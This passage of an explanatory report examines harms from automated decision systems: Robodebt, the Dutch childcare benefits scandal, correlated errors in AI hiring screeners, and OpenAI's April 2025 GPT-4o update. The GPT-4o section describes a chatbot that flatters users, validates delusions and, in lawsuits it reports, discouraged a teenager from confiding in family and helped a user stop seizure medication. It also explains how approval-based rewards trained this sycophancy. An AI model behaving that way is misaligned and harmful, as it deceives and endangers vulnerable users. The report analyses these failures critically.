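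Tribunal members were more sceptical. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it. Because these decisions were private, the department could correct the debt of the person who had appealed and carry on averaging everyone else's income. A May 2018 recommendation against challenging one ruling included the warning that a challenge would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena". The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable.

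Given the 114 decisions in the department's favour and the Ombudsman's report, some officials could have honestly believed that the law was unsettled. But the department could have settled it by appealing. The judge in the 2021 case said that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or taking the question to a court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now quotes that passage as a lesson for agencies.

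Ministers told the public that the debts were sound. The New Daily (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that one minister, Stuart Robert, cited statistics about the debts' accuracy "which he knew could not be right". Another minister, Christian Porter, did not seek advice on the scheme's legal basis in early 2017. The Royal Commission thought prompt advice would probably have exposed the illegality and ended the scheme.

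By then the system had been running at full scale for only about four months, and apart from the pause in early 2017, it continued for nearly three more years. If the government had shut it down in January 2017, it would have avoided about 34 of the 38 months between the full launch and the end. Better detection would have made little difference after that point, because newspapers had already reported the faults.

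### What refunds could not undo

The government refunded most of the money quickly after promising in 2020 to cancel the debts and repay what it had collected. By the time it settled the class action that November, it had returned A$707.9 million, or 94% of the total.

Compensation took much longer. The first settlement added A$112 million. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) reports that this covered only interest and that about half of the victims were due to receive less than A$100. The Royal Commission then published documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two members of the class action used this evidence to seek an appeal, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation.

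Under the second settlement, which Beach (2026) approved in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, eligible people can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or submit evidence of greater losses, with compensation for psychiatric injury capped at A$50,000. Only about 116,000 people had registered. The last payments are due in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Together, the two settlements will cost up to A$660.5 million, almost as much as the government wrongly collected. The scheme had been part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion.

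Refunds could not undo the deaths connected with the scheme. The Royal Commission knew of at least three suicides and was confident that there had been others. Beach goes further and refers to "many documented cases" of deaths connected to the debts, but there is no reliable total. The second settlement allows claims by people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

A figure of 2,030 deaths, common on social media, counts deaths from any cause, not only suicides. *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* (McCutchan) traces it to a department's answer to a senator. It covers everyone who died after receiving one of 925,000 letters about their income between July 2016 and October 2018. That is about one death for every 456 letters, and some people in any group of that size will die of ordinary causes within two years. The department did not record causes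 of death, so the data cannot support the claim of 2,000 suicides or show how many there were.

The scheme continued after officials learned of suicides that relatives had linked to the debts. Alan Tudge, the minister for the department that ran it, knew of at least two by July 2017, according to findings quoted in the National Indigenous Times' *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities*. Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that the deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases but did not lead either department to review the whole scheme.

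Many more people lived with distress that a later refund could not undo. One woman told the Royal Commission that she had felt suicidal for months, and that her worst day was when a debt collector took money from her account and she could not pay her daughter's medical expenses. The damage to public trust is harder to establish. Kate Chaney, an Australian member of parliament, argues in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) that restoring trust in the public service requires openness about automated decisions. Her statement is evidence that trust remains a political issue, but it does not measure how much trust was lost.

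### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a system closer to what people usually mean by AI contributed to a similar disaster. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents (26,000 by an early estimate) of childcare benefit fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model, introduced in 2013, that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, so foreign nationals could receive higher scores than otherwise similar Dutch applicants. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand but could not see what had raised the scores.

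The model selected people for scrutiny, and harsh rules then made the harm worse. The authority could demand a whole year's benefit back for a small paperwork mistake, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The harm had started years before the model was in use, so the model did not cause all of it. The affair also suggests that keeping a person in the process offers little protection if that person cannot question the score and has to apply an unfair rule.

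### Officials, software and the missing check

One objection is that officials caused these harms and the software only did as they intended. The evidence for this is strong in Robodebt's case. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

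Averaging did not require the online system. During 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's figure if a recipient did not respond. The fault was in the rule, so a clerk who followed it would have reached the same wrong answer.

But automation removed the step at which staff used to catch such errors. Under the old process, a compliance officer chose the files most likely to contain an overpayment, reviewed them and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the mismatch, the officer asked the employer for more detailed pay records. For the casual worker in the example, those records would have shown that her pay stopped in December. The officer could then have avoided charging her without knowing that averaging was unlawful or needing a minister's agreement.

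When a recipient did not reply, the new system raised a debt. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and the department sometimes wrote to addresses that were years out of date. Officials also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push recipients towards the website, because the expected savings depended on using fewer staff. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

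Automation also made the planned scale affordable. The original proposal covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which staff would have needed 43 years to review at the old rate of 20,000 a year. The government could have hired more people, and it eventually had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries, but paying staff to review every file properly would have consumed much of the expected saving.

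Officials are therefore responsible for the rule and for keeping it, while automation let them apply a bad rule to so many people without anyone examining their files. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether the law had to change. It also recommended that agencies that automate decisions explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules, and it asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Kyrou believes that new tribunal rules, which require the publication of significant decisions, would have made the scheme's illegality public by March 2017, though he concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling by settling the case.

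## One model behind many employers: automated hiring

People on Australian benefits had to deal with a single welfare agency, whereas job applicants can try many employers, so one firm's mistaken rejection usually means losing only one job. But if many firms screen applicants with the same model, a single fault can shut the same person out of all of them. Such correlated failure is the main way breadth could make a harm worse as well as more common.

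Suppose that a million qualified people each apply to three employers, and that each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the employers share a model that makes identical decisions, anyone who fails at the first employer also fails at the other two:

| Wrongful rejections per person | Independent errors | One shared model |
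|---|---|---|
| None | 729,000 people | 900,000 people |
| One | 243,000 | 0 |
| Two | 27,000 | 0 |
| Three | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Both columns add up to 300,000 wrongful rejections, and an audit of any one employer would find the same 10% error rate in each case. Fewer people are wrongly rejected at least once under the shared model, but 100 times as many are wrongly rejected for all three jobs. A third rejection probably hurts more than a first, because someone with no offers may run out of savings.

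Researchers call this "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled it mathematically in 2021. In their model, which Hedden and Raghavan (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, two firms hire one candidate each. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate one that both can use. In some cases each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two would hire better people on average if both used their own, because two independent rankings contain more information than one.

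In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and four co-authors shifted attention from firms to applicants. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they introduced a measure of the extent to which separate systems exclude the same people, particularly when the systems share components.

### The case against Workday

The best-known legal challenge to shared screening software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a US federal court in California. Workday sells software that employers use to manage recruitment and staff. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him on all three grounds. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports 80 to 100 rejections. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that he claimed to have sent more than 158 applications. One rejection arrived at about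 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had read his application.

Workday denies the claims. It says that its tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions. The tools count as narrow unless they turn out to run on a general-purpose model.

The plaintiffs call Workday "a primary gateway" to the job market. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports the company's figure of almost one million applications a day in 2024. This overstates the reach of the disputed tools, because some employers use the platform without its AI features. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) cites Reuters for a figure from court filings that more than 80% of US employers use AI to recruit or screen applicants. That figure covers every vendor's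 tools, so it doesn't show how many employers share a model.

Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let others proceed on the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. According to Akin's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed*, an earlier ruling accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers because they had plausibly delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. That ruling lets an applicant sue the vendor of shared software instead of the many employers that use it.

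In 2026 Lin also held that federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. On 22 June she allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she relied on the allegation that Workday designs and operates the tools from its California headquarters. HR Dive reports that she also revived the disability claim of one plaintiff, who links her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed a race-based disparate-impact claim, which ITPro says concerned Asian Americans. Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* calls the case a "proposed class complaint" with four named plaintiffs. By August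 2026 the court had not decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

Even if Mobley's account is accurate, a hundred rejections do not prove that a shared fault caused them. An applicant with a 2% chance of success at each employer would have a 13% chance of being rejected by all hundred if the decisions were independent. Telling bad luck from a shared fault requires results from many applicants at many employers.

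### Four million applications through one vendor

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained results of this kind from pymetrics, a vendor of narrow screening models. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in a role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. The other applicants, 42% on average, are unlikely to reach a human recruiter. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so one poor performance counted at every pymetrics client they applied to during that time.

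The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. As a rough comparison, if four models had each independently rejected 42% of applicants, only 3% would have been rejected by all four. Bommasani and colleagues made a more exact comparison using each position's rejection rate. They found that more people were rejected for every position they applied for than independence would predict, however many applications they made.

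Some employers shared a model, but few applicants encountered the same model at two companies. Most of the excess therefore came from different models that scored the same gameplay similarly.

To find out whether anyone would be rejected by every model, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Everyone received at least 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also ran a more realistic simulation, in which people applied more widely than they had in reality, but only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually tried. People then needed 25 applications to cut the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. This is a real burden, but a much milder one than under the shared model in the table above, where further applications would not help.

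The study didn't measure how good the applicants were, so the excess is hard to interpret. Even independent screeners would treat strong and weak applicants fairly consistently, so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct. Bommasani and colleagues compare the result with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, so differences in quality could hardly have produced a correlation. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the pymetrics result came from shared faults and how much from real differences between people.

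### Different language models, similar mistakes

Employers that use language models might make the same mistakes even if they buy from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Good models agree on right answers, so the researchers took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

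In the larger set of models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In the smaller set, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

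Pairs of models agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for those factors. If the same holds in hiring, more accurate models would make fewer wrongful rejections, but a larger share of the remaining ones would fall on the same people.

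Kim and colleagues had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, up to 20 employers advertised the same job and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% got none. If all the employers shared one model, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same quarter. Using a variety of models therefore prevented most of the exclusion, but still left out far more applicants than independent choices would. The researchers acknowledge that some of those left out were probably poor fits for the job.

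Their newest models dated from 2024, and later findings are mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 1 means errors rise and fall together perfectly, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.90 among a group of lower-ranked models, but only 0.12 between the two best, Claude and Gemini. The same pair's correlation in the forecasting study was 0.74. How much error models share evidently depends on the task, and more accurate models do not always make more similar mistakes.

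The result closest to hiring comes from *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), in which three language models disagreed on the final judgment for 39% of résumés. The models were far from interchangeable, but they agreed more often than chance, since three random yes-or-no judgments would disagree 75% of the time. Their agreement could reflect good judgment as well as shared error.

Two employers using the same model may also get different decisions because they write different instructions and job descriptions. The layout of a résumé can matter too. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave six language model set-ups several versions of each résumé, with the same evidence of competence but different wording, structure and polish. The models' decisions were unstable across versions. This instability can give a rejected applicant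 another chance, but only because it makes the decisions more arbitrary.

Changing the prompt may vary a model's hiring decisions less than employers hope. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wu and others, which found that new prompts and randomness settings did not fix the lack of variety in a single model's output on tasks such as writing code. That work studied generated text, so it's only indirect evidence about hiring decisions. A better remedy may be to deliberately build models that differ. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, but adds that ordinary training often fails to produce this diversity.

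### The number of jobs stays the same

Hedden and Raghavan think that critics have exaggerated the danger, although Raghavan helped to found the field. They argue that employers have a roughly fixed number of jobs to fill. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. An employer moves down its list when its first choice takes another offer. A candidate whom every employer ranks second can still end up without a job if each employer has a different favourite. On this view, the 100,000 people in the worked example would lose jobs that other applicants would gain.

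A second simulation by Kim and colleagues had 60 applicants and 30 employers with one job each, so at least half the applicants had to go without work under any arrangement. When all employers used the same model, the successful applicants got jobs with employers they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one doubled an applicant's chance of a job, but increased it sevenfold when employers' preferences were random.

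Employers hired the best-rated people when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models made more correlated errors than randomly chosen models. Greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety, which suggests that employers will tend to converge on the leading models by choice.

Even when the number of jobs is fixed, the severity of the harm also depends on how long the same people stay out of work. Ten people without work for a year may suffer more lasting harm than forty people without work for three months each, though the total time is the same. Bommasani and colleagues cite research linking long unemployment to worse health and fewer interviews later. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance, so its rankings will change. The stored game results at pymetrics are a partial counterexample,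 because an applicant could not replace them for most of a year.

### Finding and fixing a shared fault

A shared fault is easier to correct than scattered ones because the vendor can fix it once for every employer, though a single update can also introduce a new fault for all of them. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when everyone's results depend on a single ranking. Detecting it still requires someone who can examine the ranking in the right way.

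Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled the company's applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline that flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Bommasani and colleagues applied the rule to each position separately and also required the gap to be statistically significant. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in about 11% of positions, which had received 26% of Black applicants' applications. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have gone through. Bommasani and colleagues could find this problem, which pooling had hidden, only because pymetrics gave them the data and agreed not to control the research.

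Mobley and the other plaintiffs have had less access. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results.

Monoculture can also remove the evidence that a rejection was wrong. When employers use different screeners, a candidate rejected by one firm may do well at another. If every firm rejects that candidate, nobody finds out how they would have done. Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated employers choosing among 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Employers who each had separate information made better choices than employers who all shared the same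 limited information, and their hiring revealed more about which candidates were best. A shared algorithm that pooled the separate information chose better still. But building one could mean collecting the views of every hiring manager, which Hedden and Raghavan concede may defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

Detection was slow at pymetrics, with more than seven years between the first applications in the data and the publication of the position-by-position results. The speed of the screening decisions made little difference to the severity of the harm, because an applicant loses the same job whether the rejection arrives in two minutes or two weeks. Reversing the harm is also harder than refunding a welfare debt, because the job has usually gone to someone else and the applicant can rarely prove that a fair screener would have led to an offer. If a narrow model always gives the same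 answer to the same data, the vendor can at least rerun old applications to identify the people affected. That may be harder with a language model whose answers vary between runs.

### From one sector to several

A narrow vendor can already reach much of one sector. By May 2023, according to figures that Bommasani and colleagues cite, over 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from HireVue, another screening company. A general model could repeat the same fault across sectors. Wang and colleagues point out that general models can make decisions in hiring, lending and housing. If such a model tended to give lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, the same person could be denied a job, a loan and a flat. The argument about fixed numbers would be weak in medicine, because one patient's missed diagnosis does not give another patient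 a correct one.

Wang and colleagues argue that one model can serve all these uses, but they do not measure whether its errors fall on the same people in each. Kim and colleagues tested models on knowledge questions and résumés, and the pymetrics data covers only hiring. A direct test would follow the same people through several kinds of decision, first with one model making every decision and then with a different model for each kind. The overlap in errors might be small, because a résumé, a credit history and a medical record contain different information and developers adapt models differently for each use. A fault in one setting may therefore never appear in another. If faults do carry over, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a bank could avoid only some of an employer's errors by using a different company's model.

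## A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too much. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week at the time. By comparison, the hiring vendor pymetrics handled about 4.2 million applications in four years. OpenAI reversed the update within days, but some users had already begun to have mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT before the update, and others had them for months afterwards.

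### How training came to reward flattery

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may measure correctness, another safety and another whether users like the answer. Engineers weight each signal, and the weights shape how the finished model behaves.

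The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

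A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose someone asks about a bad business idea. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward, the candid answer gets a higher reward than the flattering one, 0.82 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery on every subject where users enjoy it.

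OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that mainly checked whether a malicious user could get help from the model. Staff also tried the model by hand, and OpenAI gave it to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions.

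The update did well in automated tests and even better in an A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But an A/B test that measures approval is poorly suited to finding a fault caused by training on approval. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022.

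OpenAI says that some of the staff who tried the model found its behaviour slightly "off" but were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. On either account, managers had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease, and they went with the metrics, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

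GPT-4o was also harder to test because it is a general system. OpenAI could measure whether it solved equations, but had not planned for how many people would ask it for deeply personal advice. The company acknowledged that this use had been much less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus.

### Five days in April, or five months

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, receives a burst of emails from users who believe ChatGPT understands them as nobody else has |
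| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and users begin to complain |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides that the model is not behaving as intended, and late that night changes its standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes after about 24 hours |

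The time to detection was three days from the start of the release, although the first complaints could have alerted OpenAI after one. The time to stop was about two days. The Sunday night change probably reduced the harm sooner because it required no new training. It altered the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives with every conversation.

These figures assume that the fault began with the April update, but Altman said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. One of them was the late March version, which OpenAI restored on 28 April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's accounts describe the restored version as more balanced, which may be true compared with the April update, but they do not mention that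 it had the same fault.

The next big change came in August, when OpenAI made a less flattering model, GPT-5, the default. On that reading, executives had a warning in March and took about five months to deal with the problem. They could not tell from the emails how common such conversations were. OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but nobody was looking for signs of psychological distress.

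### Why OpenAI could withdraw the model

OpenAI could reverse the update in a day because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. A user's phone or browser sends text to those computers and receives an answer, so when OpenAI changes the model, every user gets the new version without installing anything. This is also why the fault had reached everyone within two days.

Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download the weights, copy them and run the model without contacting the developer again. If someone discovers a fault, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but it cannot delete the copies people already have. Some of those people may also have retrained the model for other purposes, so the fault can remain in models with different names. One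 advantage of released weights is that a bad update reaches only the people who choose to install it.

A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it, but may have reasons not to. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality.

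OpenAI kept GPT-4o itself in the consumer app until 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. That was more than nine months after the rollback.

### Users in crisis

OpenAI's accounts do not estimate how many people the April update harmed. Looking at ChatGPT more broadly, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In one case, ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. The true number could be much higher, because reporters can find only the cases that patients, families or doctors are willing to discuss. But some of these people might have become ill without a chatbot.

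OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post from October of that year, estimates how many users show signs of distress in a given week. The right-hand column applies its percentages to the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had by then:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
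| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and cannot be added to get a total. The figures are also uncertain, because even a small error rate can distort the count of a rare condition. If 500 in every million users really showed signs of psychosis, a detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged only one in 2,000 of the others would flag about 950 people, more than half of them wrongly. OpenAI warns that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases.

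The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Among hundreds of millions of people, many will be in crisis in any given week, and some will mention it to a chatbot. The sample is from after GPT-5's release, so it cannot show whether more people were in crisis during the spring, when the default model was most flattering.

A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to testing whether chatbot use causes harm. It followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, which could mean that heavy use does harm or that lonely and unhappy people use chatbots more.

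There is better evidence that OpenAI could have reduced the risk. Clinicians compared the models' answers in difficult conversations. In those about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, they judged that the October version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, and in those about suicide and self-harm, 52% fewer. OpenAI organised this comparison, and the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. But a separate study by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists also found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, though still poor at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation.

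### The lawsuits over deaths

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025, before the April update. His parents allege that it encouraged him to take his own life. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's denial, in which the company attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of the product.

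By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families have taken their claims to a court in San Francisco, where they will learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. One suit, dated 27 October in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), concerns Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o helped her come off her medication and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died the day before OpenAI removed the model. The company called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT.

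LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a suicide in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The boy's parents say he had used ChatGPT for homework and hobbies for nearly three years before he began asking it about philosophy and then about ending his life. If their account is right, retiring that model did not remove the danger.

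States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the eight accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and they want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, adds that they also allege it gave dangerous medical advice. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so the number of suits overstates how many states reached these conclusions independently. As of mid-October, no court had established the allegations.

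### A harm without a first day

A user who slides into a delusion over three months of conversation has no single event to report. Each message may look harmless, and the harm may come from repeated reassurance. A deleted database, by comparison, has an exact time of deletion, and even Robodebt, which ran for years, sent its victims letters naming the sum they supposedly owed. OpenAI says it struggles to recognise risks that develop in conversation because the signals can be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in ordinary exchanges. After the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

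The person at risk may also be unlikely to complain. Job applicants resent being rejected, but someone whom a chatbot has convinced that they are a genius may be delighted with the chatbot. Their ratings and daily visits then look like evidence that the product works.

Generality makes this harder to watch for because people start using a system for new purposes without telling anyone. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults under 50 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. As of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder. A company selling a therapy program would know that its customers might be in distress, whereas OpenAI's customers had come for help with homework, recipes and code.

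Still, OpenAI had early warning of the danger. In 2020 its staff looked into Replika, an app that used an OpenAI model to power artificial friends. Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She said that some of the later harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

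### What reporting rules would catch

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents, but most of the rules assume that an incident has a beginning and an end. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested how well such rules work for other kinds of harm. They took eight criteria of their own for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented incidents.

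Assessors apply the criteria in order. AI must have been a cause, and the incident must be within scope. Assessors then escalate some events immediately, such as help with a biological weapon or the theft of a model's weights. They group the remaining incidents by root cause and ask whether the harm is at least level 4 on the five-level severity scale, whether it crosses borders, whether it is permanent, and whether a near miss has exposed a wider weakness.

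Five incidents qualified for escalation and two for a lesser alert. The other three did not meet the criteria: an alleged poison plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed, a set of military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. In the last case, the assessors reasoned that ChatGPT could have revealed the danger but had not caused it. That follows from the first gate, but it also means the criteria exclude cases where a company sees a threat and doesn't report it.

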